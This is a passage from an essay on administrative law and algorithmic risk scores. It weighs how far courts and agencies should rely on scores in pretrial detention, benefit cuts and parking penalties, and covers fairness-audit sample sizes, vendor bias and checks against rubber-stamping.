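High stakes can also be a reason to follow a score. Suppose a score is wrong in 10 cases out of 100 and the official who would otherwise decide is wrong in 15. Ignoring the score then costs an extra $5,000 per 100 cases if each mistake costs $1,000, and an extra $500,000 if each mistake costs $100,000. The score deserves the same weight in both situations, but giving it less does more damage when the stakes are higher.

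Coglianese and Lai (2022), in *Assessing Automated Administration*, argue that a government agency should ask whether a tool does better than the people now doing the job, not whether it is perfect. They list ways in which officials go wrong, including fatigue, racial bias and looking for evidence that confirms what they already believe. They add that due process might eventually require algorithms where they are fairer and more consistent than people. But they do not conclude that officials should rely more on a score as the stakes rise. For grave decisions they recommend careful testing and often public consultation, because using algorithms in these cases is likely to cause controversy and lawsuits.

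Refusing a good tool can lead to worse results. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq gives the example of Flint, Michigan, which in 2018 stopped using a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes. The city gave in to pressure from residents and went back to having people choose the sites, and it found defective pipes far less often.

A court cannot test a prediction about a man it keeps in jail the way a crew can test one about a pipe by digging it up. Coglianese and Lai cite research by Kleinberg and his colleagues suggesting that an algorithm could reduce jailing before trial by up to 42% without any increase in crime, but that result comes from simulated releases. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain that the researchers built a complex machine-learning model for the comparison, whereas most risk tools now in use rely on older and simpler statistics. The 42% figure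 is therefore weak evidence of what a court would gain from the PSA.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also separate three claims that people often confuse: that a score predicts the outcome, that it predicts better than a judge, and that judges decide better when they see it. Evidence for the first does not establish the other two. Researchers often test the first claim with a measure called AUC. For missed hearings, AUC is the chance that a tool scores a randomly chosen person who misses a hearing higher than one who attends. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A review of six pretrial tools, including the PSA and COMPAS, found values from 0.64 to 0.73 for the outcomes they predict, so the tools put roughly a third of such pairs in the wrong order. These values are useful, but they don't measure how well a judge would rank the same people.

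A score can also make fewer mistakes than an official and still do more harm. Suppose the official's 15 mistakes are 5 needless jailings and 10 missed hearings, while the score's 10 mistakes are 9 needless jailings and 1 missed hearing. If a needless jailing is four times as bad as a missed hearing, the official's mistakes do 30 units of harm and the score's do 37. Higher stakes then make following the score worse. Coglianese and Lai therefore insist that an agency state its goals, and the trade-offs between them, with mathematical precision before it automates a task.

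They also require plenty of data on people like those the tool will score. Such data are harder to get for the gravest outcomes, which are usually rare. A county sees many missed hearings but few killings by people it has released, so a score's advantage may be easiest to measure where mistakes matter least. The official must also do worse than the score, and studies of judges who override scores differ on how often that happens.

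Doing better than current practice is also a modest standard. A county that compares a score only with its judges' current decisions may overlook a cheaper improvement, such as giving each hearing ten more minutes or reminding defendants of their court dates.

### Evidence without authority

Courts defer to an agency partly because a legislature gave it the decision and because it must answer for its reasons. A legislature rarely chooses a particular score, and nobody can question a score about its reasons. Some critics conclude that a score deserves evidential weight but no deference. Giving a score evidential weight means letting it change an estimate as far as its reliability justifies, while a court that defers may let a decision stand even though it would have decided differently.

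*Administrative Law in the Automated State* (Coglianese 2021) gives an example of evidential weight, though it uses the example to defend automation. An official who fines a food company for storing food at too high a temperature has to show that her thermometer gives accurate readings, but she doesn't have to explain how it works. If someone proves that the thermometer was next to an oven, nobody upholds the fine out of deference to the reading.

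Whether the judge defers to the score or treats it as evidence could decide the detention hearing. Suppose the man proves that he missed both hearings because he was in another county's jail. If the judge defers, she asks whether 5 was a reasonable result on the record, and it was. If she treats the score as evidence, she asks how much she can still learn from it now that the missed hearings have an innocent explanation, which is probably very little.

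If testing shows that a score is much more accurate than the judge, it may deserve most of the weight in her estimate, even if she does not defer to it. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) discusses preemptionism, the view that a user should let a more reliable system's answer replace her own reasons, because mixing in her own opinion would only make the result worse. Lange prefers to treat the answer as one reason among others.

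Decision theory favors Lange's view if the judge's errors are independent of the score's. It can favor preemptionism if the judge and the score rely on the same criminal record and the judge is less accurate than the score.

Lange would have people follow a reliable system by default but reconsider when the question falls outside the area where the system was validated, when there is evidence of systematic bias or repeated errors, when an equally reliable source disagrees, or when they know something the system probably missed, such as the man's time in another jail. The exception for bias is too broad if it leads people to discard a score whose bias has been measured, because they can correct for that bias.

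Calo and Citron mainly argue that agencies weaken their own claim to deference when they adopt software they cannot explain or control. They would still let agencies adopt tools that add to what the agencies know.

Coglianese thinks automation can strengthen expertise and accountability. The Veterans Administration uses an algorithm to identify patients at high risk of suicide because, as one of its psychiatrists admitted, medical experts are bad at identifying them. Software also applies the goals its designers set, whereas thousands of officials may drift from them. He expects courts to accept a system if the agency using it explains its purpose and general design and shows that tests confirm its results.

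The thermometer is easier to trust than a risk score, because another thermometer can confirm its reading immediately. Software also does not always carry out the law faithfully. Calo and Citron describe a Colorado benefits system that applied more than 900 rules the state had never put through public rulemaking. It cut off breast cancer patients' Medicaid cover by applying income and asset limits that no law had authorised. Citron argued in earlier work that courts should not defer to policy that programmers change in this way, though she expected courts would rarely get to review it.

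A legislature could give a score authority by adopting its point table in a statute after public debate. A judge who then applied the table would be following the legislature, whether or not the table predicted well. This would answer the objection that nobody with authority chose the score, but somebody would still have to explain the result and correct mistakes.

Calo and Citron's article and Coglianese's article both appeared in 2021, before *Loper Bright*. Since that decision, an agency that builds its own reading of a statute into software can no longer expect a court to defer to that reading, though courts may still defer to its findings of fact, including those it bases on a score.

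Public approval is poor evidence that anyone is really accountable for a decision. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, asked 7,651 people in two experiments to evaluate sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. Participants saw machine decisions as less fair than those of a human judge. Having a human review the algorithm's recommendation removed this difference overall, even when the review was minimal, though among Black liberals the difference only shrank. Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which token oversight makes a bad process look legitimate.

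### A person or a statistic

Some people object to using even accurate scores, because it means judging a person by how others behaved. The man's own missed hearings add points to his score, but how many points they add depends on what other defendants did. On this view, he has a right to have a person consider him as an individual, and that right matters more when he has more to lose.

Huq considers several arguments for a right to a human decision but rejects a general right. American law guarantees an acceptable rate of error across many cases, not a correct result in each one, and machines often make fewer errors than people. Software's decisions can also rest on reasons, because its designers choose what it predicts and which data it uses. Governments also routinely apply generalisations to individuals, such as when they require people to wear seatbelts or schoolchildren to be vaccinated.

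The seatbelt comparison is weak for detention. A seatbelt law imposes a small burden on everyone, whereas detention confines one person for months, partly because of how other people behaved. Huq's distinction between blaming someone for a past act and predicting a future one is more helpful. He adapts an example from the philosopher Martin Smith. A man knows that his laptop's screensaver is blue nine-tenths of the time, so he believes it is blue now. His friend looks at the screen and sees blue. Both have good grounds for betting on blue, but only the friend's belief depends on what the screen is showing.

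Courts have sometimes refused to hold a person liable on statistics alone. A Massachusetts court said in 1945 that "mathematical chances" were not enough. Huq draws on work by Enoch, Spectre and Fisher to explain why such a refusal can make sense. If courts held people responsible because people like them usually break the law, nobody would gain anything by obeying it. But he doubts that an accused person can complain on this ground, since deterring crime is the state's concern. He sees no similar objection to using statistics in bail decisions, which predict what someone will do.

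Huq is too quick to dismiss the individual's interest, because people also have an interest in being able to stay out of jail by behaving well. The failure-to-appear score leaves the man some control, since he can usually avoid missing a hearing. A score based on his neighborhood would not give him that control, even if it predicted just as accurately.

The objection also assumes that human judges treat people as individuals. Manchanda and colleagues tested how well simple rules could reproduce the bail decisions of 21 magistrates in Harris County. Each rule was a decision tree of up to five yes-or-no questions about matters such as age and pending cases. For 17 of the 21 magistrates, the rules matched at least 85% of the decisions tested.

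That figure overstates how mechanically the magistrates decided. Before testing the rules, the researchers removed about 18% of the cases because none of their good models could predict the decision. When they read the paperwork for 100 of these cases, they found mistakes on some forms, but in other cases the magistrate knew something that the data left out, such as a charge in another county or how violent an assault had been. One magistrate released a defendant who said he had missed court because he was in custody elsewhere.

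A predictable magistrate may also have listened carefully and found nothing unusual. The study did not examine how defendants behaved after release, so it cannot show whether the unusual decisions were better than a simple rule's. Manchanda and colleagues do not want software to replace judges, partly because someone has to intervene when the data about a person are wrong.

Huq tentatively suggests replacing the right to a human decision with a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". The tool making the decision must not rely on flawed training data and must meet the industry's usual performance standards, so a calibrated score alone is not enough. He leaves open exactly what due process, privacy and equality would require of the tool.

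His proposal would protect people who do not know enough to ask for a review, because repairing a tool helps everyone it scores. But the industry's usual standards may be low, and even a good tool can be wrong about a man who missed court because he was in jail. Testing finds faults that recur across many cases, so a right to a well-tested tool is a poor substitute for a right to a hearing, which can uncover unusual facts about one person.

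People may also want a human to acknowledge their situation. Coglianese sees a lack of empathy as the main danger of an automated state and wants agencies to make sure people can still speak to a person. Huq points out that automation can sometimes be easier on people, because those who claim welfare may feel less ashamed if no official is judging them.

### Disqualify the system or discount it?

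Courts disqualified the mayor in *Tumey*, who earned money only when he convicted, but let the insurer in *Glenn* keep deciding claims and deferred to it slightly less. If a score's vendor earns more from harsh results, officials could likewise stop using the score or defer to it slightly less.

When private companies make public decisions, the usual danger is that they will serve themselves. Coglianese and Lai think that algorithms avoid this danger because operators set their goals, provided the operators act responsibly and answer to the public. A vendor that earns a share of the money its refusals save has a reason not to meet that condition.

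Discounting makes more sense for software than it did for MetLife, because a tester can often measure the software's bias and subtract it. This works only if an independent tester can examine the version in use and compare its results with a trustworthy measure of what should have happened. The vendor must also not change the software after the test, or the agency will be correcting for the old version's bias.

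With a cutoff of 0, the judge would learn nothing about the man from the county's recommendation, so she would have no reason to give it even reduced weight. She could still use the score itself.

Disqualification has purposes besides accuracy. It protects people who never appeal, as the Supreme Court recognised in *Ward*, and it prevents temptation. Disclosing a bias offers weaker protection, as the coin experiment showed, so it is better for an agency to correct the score before anyone sees it.

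Disqualifying the mayor removed his judgment as well as his financial interest. An agency can sometimes keep the software and remove only the conflict of interest, by paying the vendor a fixed fee or having someone else run the system. That removes the incentive for future bias, but the agency still has to test for bias already in the software.

Neither *Tumey* nor *Glenn* is much help with group bias, because subtracting points only for one racial group may itself be unlawful discrimination. Changing what the software predicts or the data behind it is often a better remedy.

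An official who rejects a biased score also needs to ask whether the person who would decide instead is less biased. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, compared professional judges with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI language model. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions, but sympathy, which influenced the judges, did not. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, judges in another experiment disagreed about which jurisdiction's law applied and sometimes made mistakes, while AI models applied the rules consistently and correctly.

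Posner suggests that such strict rule-following may be a weakness, because law students decide in a similar way and few people would want them as judges. Whether sympathy counts as partiality depends on what the law allows the judge to consider. If she may consider hardship, sympathy can help her notice it, but she is being partial if she releases a man because he is charming.

Race was among the 15 most important variables in the models for 12 of the 21 Harris County magistrates. This doesn't prove that race changed their decisions, because it may stand in for facts missing from the data. Still, we can't assume that leaving the decision to these magistrates would remove group bias. Calo and Citron respond that automation replaces a possible human bias with a guaranteed systemic one. This is too strong, because a particular tool may have no serious bias to spread.

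### What each side would have to show

People who want officials to follow the courts' weighting need evidence that extra caution in grave cases prevents more harmful mistakes than it causes. An agency could gather this evidence by randomly choosing some grave cases for closer review and comparing their results with those of the other grave cases. People who want officials to rely more on a score need to compare its mistakes with those of the officials it would replace, counting each kind of mistake separately. They need figures from the place where the score would be used, rather than a national average, and for the gravest decisions they want it to influence.

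Suppose a legislature openly adopted a published and well-tested point table. Critics who would give scores no deference would have to explain what was still missing. Those who favor deference have to name an official who understands the score and can correct it.

Defenders of individual hearings need to show that officials learn relevant facts there and use them well. The Harris County paperwork shows that magistrates learn such facts, but to find out how well they use them, a court would have to track what people did after release. Anyone who wants to replace hearings with better tools would need to show how those tools would find the same facts.

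If a vendor profits from harsh results, people who want to keep using its score need an independent measurement of the current version's bias and a correction that works. Those who want to disqualify the score need to show that its replacement would be less biased, or defend the Supreme Court's view in *Tumey* that some financial interests are unacceptable even when the decision looks right.

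## How would an agency set reliance for a particular decision?

Agencies have to use or refuse scores before anyone has all of this evidence, but they can still choose their level of reliance deliberately. An agency would identify what the person could lose and whether the agency could restore it, estimate the harm from both kinds of error, compare the score's mistakes with an official's, and check for partiality. It would then decide how much to rely on the score and what evidence would change that decision. The table gives illustrative starting figures for three decisions.

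| | Parking penalty | Benefit cut | Detention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interest | $60 | $4,800 a year | 30 days of liberty, perhaps a job |
| Reversible? | Yes, by refund | Partly, because back pay comes late | No |
| Cost of acting wrongly | $80 | $9,600 | No agreed price |
| Cost of wrongly not acting | $60 | $4,800 | No agreed price |
| Wrongful actions per 100, software alone | 3 | 10 | 65 |
| Wrongful actions per 100, official alone | 5 | 15 | Unknown |

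The last two rows count only actions against people. For the first two decisions, we assume that software and officials wrongly leave the same number of people alone.

### A $60 parking penalty

A city's cameras photograph parked cars, and software decides which ones have overstayed. A wrongful penalty costs the driver $60 and perhaps $20 worth of time. By the threshold formula, the software should issue a penalty only when the car is at least 57% likely to have overstayed (80 / 140).

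A clerk could check each photograph for $5. Even if she caught every mistake, the city would spend $500 per 100 photographs to prevent 3 wrongful penalties, so checking breaks even only if each wrongful penalty does about $167 of harm. If each does $80 of harm, checking every photograph isn't worth the money. The city should let the software issue penalties alone and have the clerk check only the ones that drivers dispute. If 40 of every 100 disputed penalties are wrong, the break-even figure falls to $12.50.

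An audit of the whole system can still be worthwhile. If the city issues 200,000 penalties a year, 6,000 are wrongful and cost drivers $480,000. A $50,000 audit is worthwhile if the resulting repairs prevent just over a tenth of the wrongful penalties.

The city keeps the fines, as the village did in *Ward*, so it should pay the vendor a flat fee and choose an auditor who does not answer to the finance office. If the audit found more than about 6 wrongful penalties per 100, checking every photograph would be worth the cost. Towing a car over an unpaid penalty takes away much more than $60, so the city would need to assess that decision separately.

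### A benefit cut worth $4,800 a year

Suppose a state's software recommends ending someone's $400 monthly payment. If the state wrongly keeps paying, it loses $4,800 by the next annual review. In the table, a wrongful cut counts as twice as bad, because losing the same money can leave a family without a home. The doubling is a value judgment, which the state should publish. With that weighting, a cut is justified only if the probability that the person is ineligible is above 67%.

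The caseworker in the earlier example charged $50 a case, corrected 40% of wrong decisions and wrongly changed 1% of right ones. Her review broke even when errors cost about $1,600 on average, and here the cheaper type of error costs three times that. For every 100 proposed cuts, she prevents $38,400 of harm to recipients, costs the state $4,320 by cancelling justified cuts, and charges $5,000.

Unequal costs also make a careless reviewer more useful. If she wrongly cancelled 5% of the justified cuts, she would add more errors than she removed, but review would still save a net $11,800 because each error she added would do half as much harm as each one she prevented.

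A caseworker should therefore decide every cut, while the software may approve or continue payments alone. Wisconsin's unemployment agency divided the work similarly during the pandemic (Ho, Martin and colleagues 2025, *Evaluation as Due Process*). Its model could release held claims, but staff handled possible refusals. An audit projected weekly error rates of 5.5% to 26.8%. Those rates are high, but officials said nobody had been denied benefits because of the tool.

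The state can also make a wrongful cut easier to undo by continuing payments until an appeal is over. If appeals take three months, this costs $1,200 for each person who appeals a justified cut. The state saves money from every cut, including wrongful ones, so it should not judge caseworkers or pay vendors by those savings. It could stop reviewing every case if wrongful cuts fell below about 2.5 per 100, because the reviews would then be worth less than this caseworker costs.

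### Thirty days' detention

Suppose the judge is considering 30 days in jail for the man with the score of 5. In *Research roundup*, published by an advocacy group, Nam-Sonenstein (2024) argues that detention disrupts people's work and lives from the first day and makes crime and missed hearings more likely. If so, even a detention that looks justified prevents less harm than the threshold formula assumes.

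Because a month of liberty has no agreed price in money, Stevenson and Mayson, in *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, asked people to compare time in jail with being the victim of a crime. The median respondent thought one day in jail was as bad as a burglary, three days as bad as a robbery, and a month as bad as an aggravated assault. On that scale, a month's detention is justified only if it prevents at least one aggravated assault. But in one study of COMPAS, only 2.5% of even the highest-risk group were rearrested for a violent offence within a month, so a court would have to detain 40 such people for a month to prevent one such arrest.

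Arrests undercount crimes, but even if police made an arrest for only one violent offence in five, preventing one offence would take eight detentions. A more serious objection is that many people would give a defendant's suffering less weight than a victim's. Stevenson and Mayson reply that the law presumes defendants innocent and forbids punishing them before trial. Their method also counts the harm of jail to everyone detained, including those who would have offended, which the simple threshold formula leaves out.

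They leave out the risk that a defendant will not return to court. But if a month in jail is worse than a missed hearing, the same reasoning rules out detention even when the defendant is certain to miss one. To justify detention, the county would need evidence of something worse, such as a plan to flee and never stand trial.

The county can decide whether a longer hearing is worthwhile without putting a dollar value on liberty. Suppose the extra time costs $150 a case and prevents 5 needless detentions per 100 cases without causing more missed hearings. Preventing each detention then costs $3,000, the same as 30 days in jail at $100 a day. The jail savings cover the cost of the longer hearings, even without counting what the defendants would have lost.

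The 65 in the table comes from the earlier assumption that 35% of released people with a score of 5 miss a hearing. The judges' figure is unknown because no one can observe which jailed people would have attended their hearings if released. The county should therefore drop its recommendation to detain everyone who scores above 4. Judges could use a low score to support quick release. When someone scores 5, they could ask about the missed hearings and try reminders or help with transport before resorting to detention. To look for partiality, the county should check whether prosecutors helped choose the cutoff, and take into account judges' fear of being blamed for releasing people.

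### When an audit can't settle the question

Each of these agencies should also test for group bias. Suppose a score is wrong in 10% of cases in one group and 15% in another. Auditors usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real gap (called 80% power) and accept a 5% risk of reporting one that doesn't exist. The formula given by Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, then requires, for groups of equal size:

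cases per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.85) / 0.05² ≈ 680

The first bracket reflects the power and the accepted risk of a false alarm, the second reflects how much the results vary by chance, and the last figure is the gap. Detecting a wider gap takes far fewer cases. MRC CBU's *Sample sizes required per group for 80 power with a two-tailed test* gives 201 per group for distinguishing 10% from 20%.

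If the audit compares false positive rates, it can use only people who would have returned to court. If they make up 65% of each group, the auditor needs about 1,050 people per group. The county also has to know which group each person belongs to. Most institutions that run these audits lack complete demographic data, according to *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025).

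Government audits are often much smaller. Ho and colleagues report that the US Labor Department checks 60 to 100 of each state's unemployment decisions every quarter. At 100 a quarter, an audit would take 17 years to collect 680 cases from a group that made up a tenth of claimants. An auditor could sample more of that group, but only if the state had made enough decisions about its members. A small county may never detain 680 people from one group.

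*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) points out that even a large gap may prove nothing when there are few cases. Small technical changes can also reverse borderline results. In *Same Model, Different People* (2026), changing how a computer carried out a model's arithmetic reversed 6 of the 17 pass-or-fail verdicts that sampling error had already left in doubt, but none of the 43 clear ones. A large dataset does not always help with small groups. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) searched 6,781 COMPAS records for groups in which a high score was less reliable than average, and could flag only women, women under 25, and white women under 25. Other groups may have had no such problem, or too few members to reveal one.

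When an audit is inconclusive, whoever has to prove their case loses. Suppose an audit finds 6 errors among 60 people in one group and 9 among 60 in the other. The measured gap is 5 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 7 points in one direction to 17 in the other. The county keeps the score if critics must prove that it is biased, but has to stop using it if the county must prove that the gap is under 5 points. Singh and colleagues build this choice into the test itself, suggesting that an outside auditor test for evidence of unfairness, while a developer might reverse the test and look for evidence of fairness.

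The burden of proof should depend on the stakes, because where the burden falls determines which mistake the agency risks. A city can reasonably keep using a score for parking penalties until someone shows that it is biased, but a county that uses one for detention should have to show that it is not. If the county drops the score, though, it has to rely on judges whose errors it has measured even less. It could instead let the score count only towards release while it collects data. If the score runs too high for one group, fewer people in that group will get quick release, but nobody will go to jail because of the score.

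English law already puts part of this burden on public bodies, as *Bridges* showed. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) add in *Unequal Uncertainty* that the duty to investigate bias begins when a public body buys the software.

### Evaluation as due process

Ho and colleagues argue that American agencies have a similar duty under *Mathews*. Courts applying that test must weigh the risk of error, which they cannot do if the agency has never measured it. They therefore conclude that an agency that adopts AI for benefits without evaluating it probably violates due process.

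A search of state unemployment websites, meant to show how little testing states had done, found 25 chatbots. Each was asked how to file a claim, what documents to bring, and whether someone who quit for health reasons could qualify. Fourteen gave a helpful answer to the first question, 8 to the second and 6 to the third. New York's chatbot, which had won an innovation award, could not answer any of the three.

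The researchers put 11 harder questions to the five chatbots that used generative AI. Indiana's and Mississippi's each got 10 right, but South Dakota's got only 3. Florida's correctly stated that a claimant needed $4,500 in earnings, then concluded that $7,000 was not enough. A chatbot's advice is not a formal decision, but someone who believes a wrong answer may never apply. The test was small, and developers may have changed the chatbots since, but it shows that a few hours of questions can find faults an agency has missed.

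The US tax agency, the IRS, has tested its telephone advice for decades. Federal auditors first did this by phoning with tax questions, and in 1987 they found that 38% of the answers were wrong or incomplete. The IRS disputed the auditors' methods and built its own system of test calls in 1988, which the auditors judged reliable the following year. By 2023, the IRS reported that about 90% of its answers to tax-law questions were correct.

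In 1989, the IRS tried software that gave staff questions to ask callers. Early results suggested a 21% improvement in accuracy, but auditors found that the IRS had not checked whether staff used the software properly, or at all. The White House budget office refused further money until the IRS did more testing. A county that compares results before and after judges receive a score could make the same mistake if it doesn't check how, or whether, judges use the score.

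Ho and colleagues accept that no existing law expressly requires all this. They also worry that testing only new software would encourage agencies to keep bad manual systems. They therefore favor continuous measurement, lighter requirements for small pilots, and comparison with the people now doing the work. That comparison can be hard to make fairly. Federal audits of unemployment decisions also penalise poor explanations, so their failure rate of 29% to 33% is not directly comparable with the results for Wisconsin's model, which look better. Courts can also require agencies to measure manual work. In Missouri, a federal judge ordered the food-assistance agency to report how long callers waited and how many applicants it refused for missing an interview.

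### Withhold an uncertain score or show it with a warning?

An agency also has to decide what officials see when a score is unsure. It can withhold the score, so that the official decides alone, or show it with a warning. Sargeant and colleagues examine both options under UK law, using hypothetical cases about loans and reoffending. They measure uncertainty by entropy, which for a predicted probability p is:

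H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

H is 0 when p is 0% or 100%, and 1 when p is 50%. A cutoff of 0.88 covers predictions between about 30% and 70%.

Such a cutoff can disadvantage minorities even if it applies equally to everyone, because software often has less data about them and so its predictions about them tend to be less certain. Under British equality law, a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a disadvantage is indirect discrimination unless it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. If a lender withholds uncertain scores, minority applicants will more often face a slower manual decision that depends on which loan officer they get. Sargeant and colleagues think the lender would struggle to justify this, because it could have improved the software or used a warning instead.

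With a warning, everyone goes through the same process, and the official keeps whatever information the score contains. Sargeant and colleagues therefore consider warnings legally safer. A warning can still be discriminatory if officials respond to it more harshly for some groups, for example by refusing a minority applicant whom the software had rated a good risk. Sargeant and colleagues ran no experiment and do not claim that warnings improve decisions. They doubt that the warnings required in *Loomis* make judges much more sceptical.

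Entropy also puts the warning in the wrong place when one error is worse than the other. The threshold for the benefit cut is 67%. An entropy cutoff of 0.88 puts a warning on a 35% prediction, which is far below the threshold, but not on a 72% prediction, which is close to it. The agency should place the warning around its own threshold.

### Signs of failure

Reviewers who approve files in seconds, as Cigna's doctors allegedly did, cannot be reading them. Slower reviews can be cursory too. Nevada has planned to use a Google tool that reportedly cuts the time needed for an unemployment appeal from several hours to five minutes. The state says people review every decision, but Ho and colleagues cite a former Labor Department official's concern about reviewers who are under pressure to clear a backlog and only have to tick a box. Five minutes may be enough for an easy case. An agency can test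 whether its reviewers are checking files properly by adding some with known mistakes and counting how many they catch.

An override rate near zero is another warning sign, but the agency needs to know what rate to expect. The caseworker in the benefits example should cancel about 5 of every 100 proposed cuts. If she cancels 1 in 1,000, either the software has become much more accurate or she is rubber-stamping the cuts. The agency can find out which from the manually decided sample that Engstrom and Ho proposed. Sargeant and colleagues also recommend that officials record why they agreed or disagreed with each prediction. They think this is probably the best protection against rubber-stamping, though nobody yet knows which kinds of record improve decisions.

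Successful appeals are better evidence of bias when both sides can appeal, as workers and employers can in unemployment insurance. If workers won 40% of their appeals and employers won 5%, the first decisions would probably be biased against workers, unless employers were bringing weaker cases. Usually only one side can appeal, so every successful appeal favors that side, and the agency has to check a sample of the decisions that nobody contested.

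Finally, an agency may move its threshold when money runs short. A budget shortfall can be a reason to review fewer cases, but it doesn't make a wrongful benefit cut less harmful. If the state lowered its threshold from 67% to 50%, it would go from treating a wrongful cut as twice as bad as an overpayment to treating the two as equally bad. A new cutoff that coincides with a shortfall, without new evidence about errors or harm, is a sign of this. The state should have to publish each change with its date and the cost ratio it implies, so that outsiders can ask whether anything besides the budget changed.
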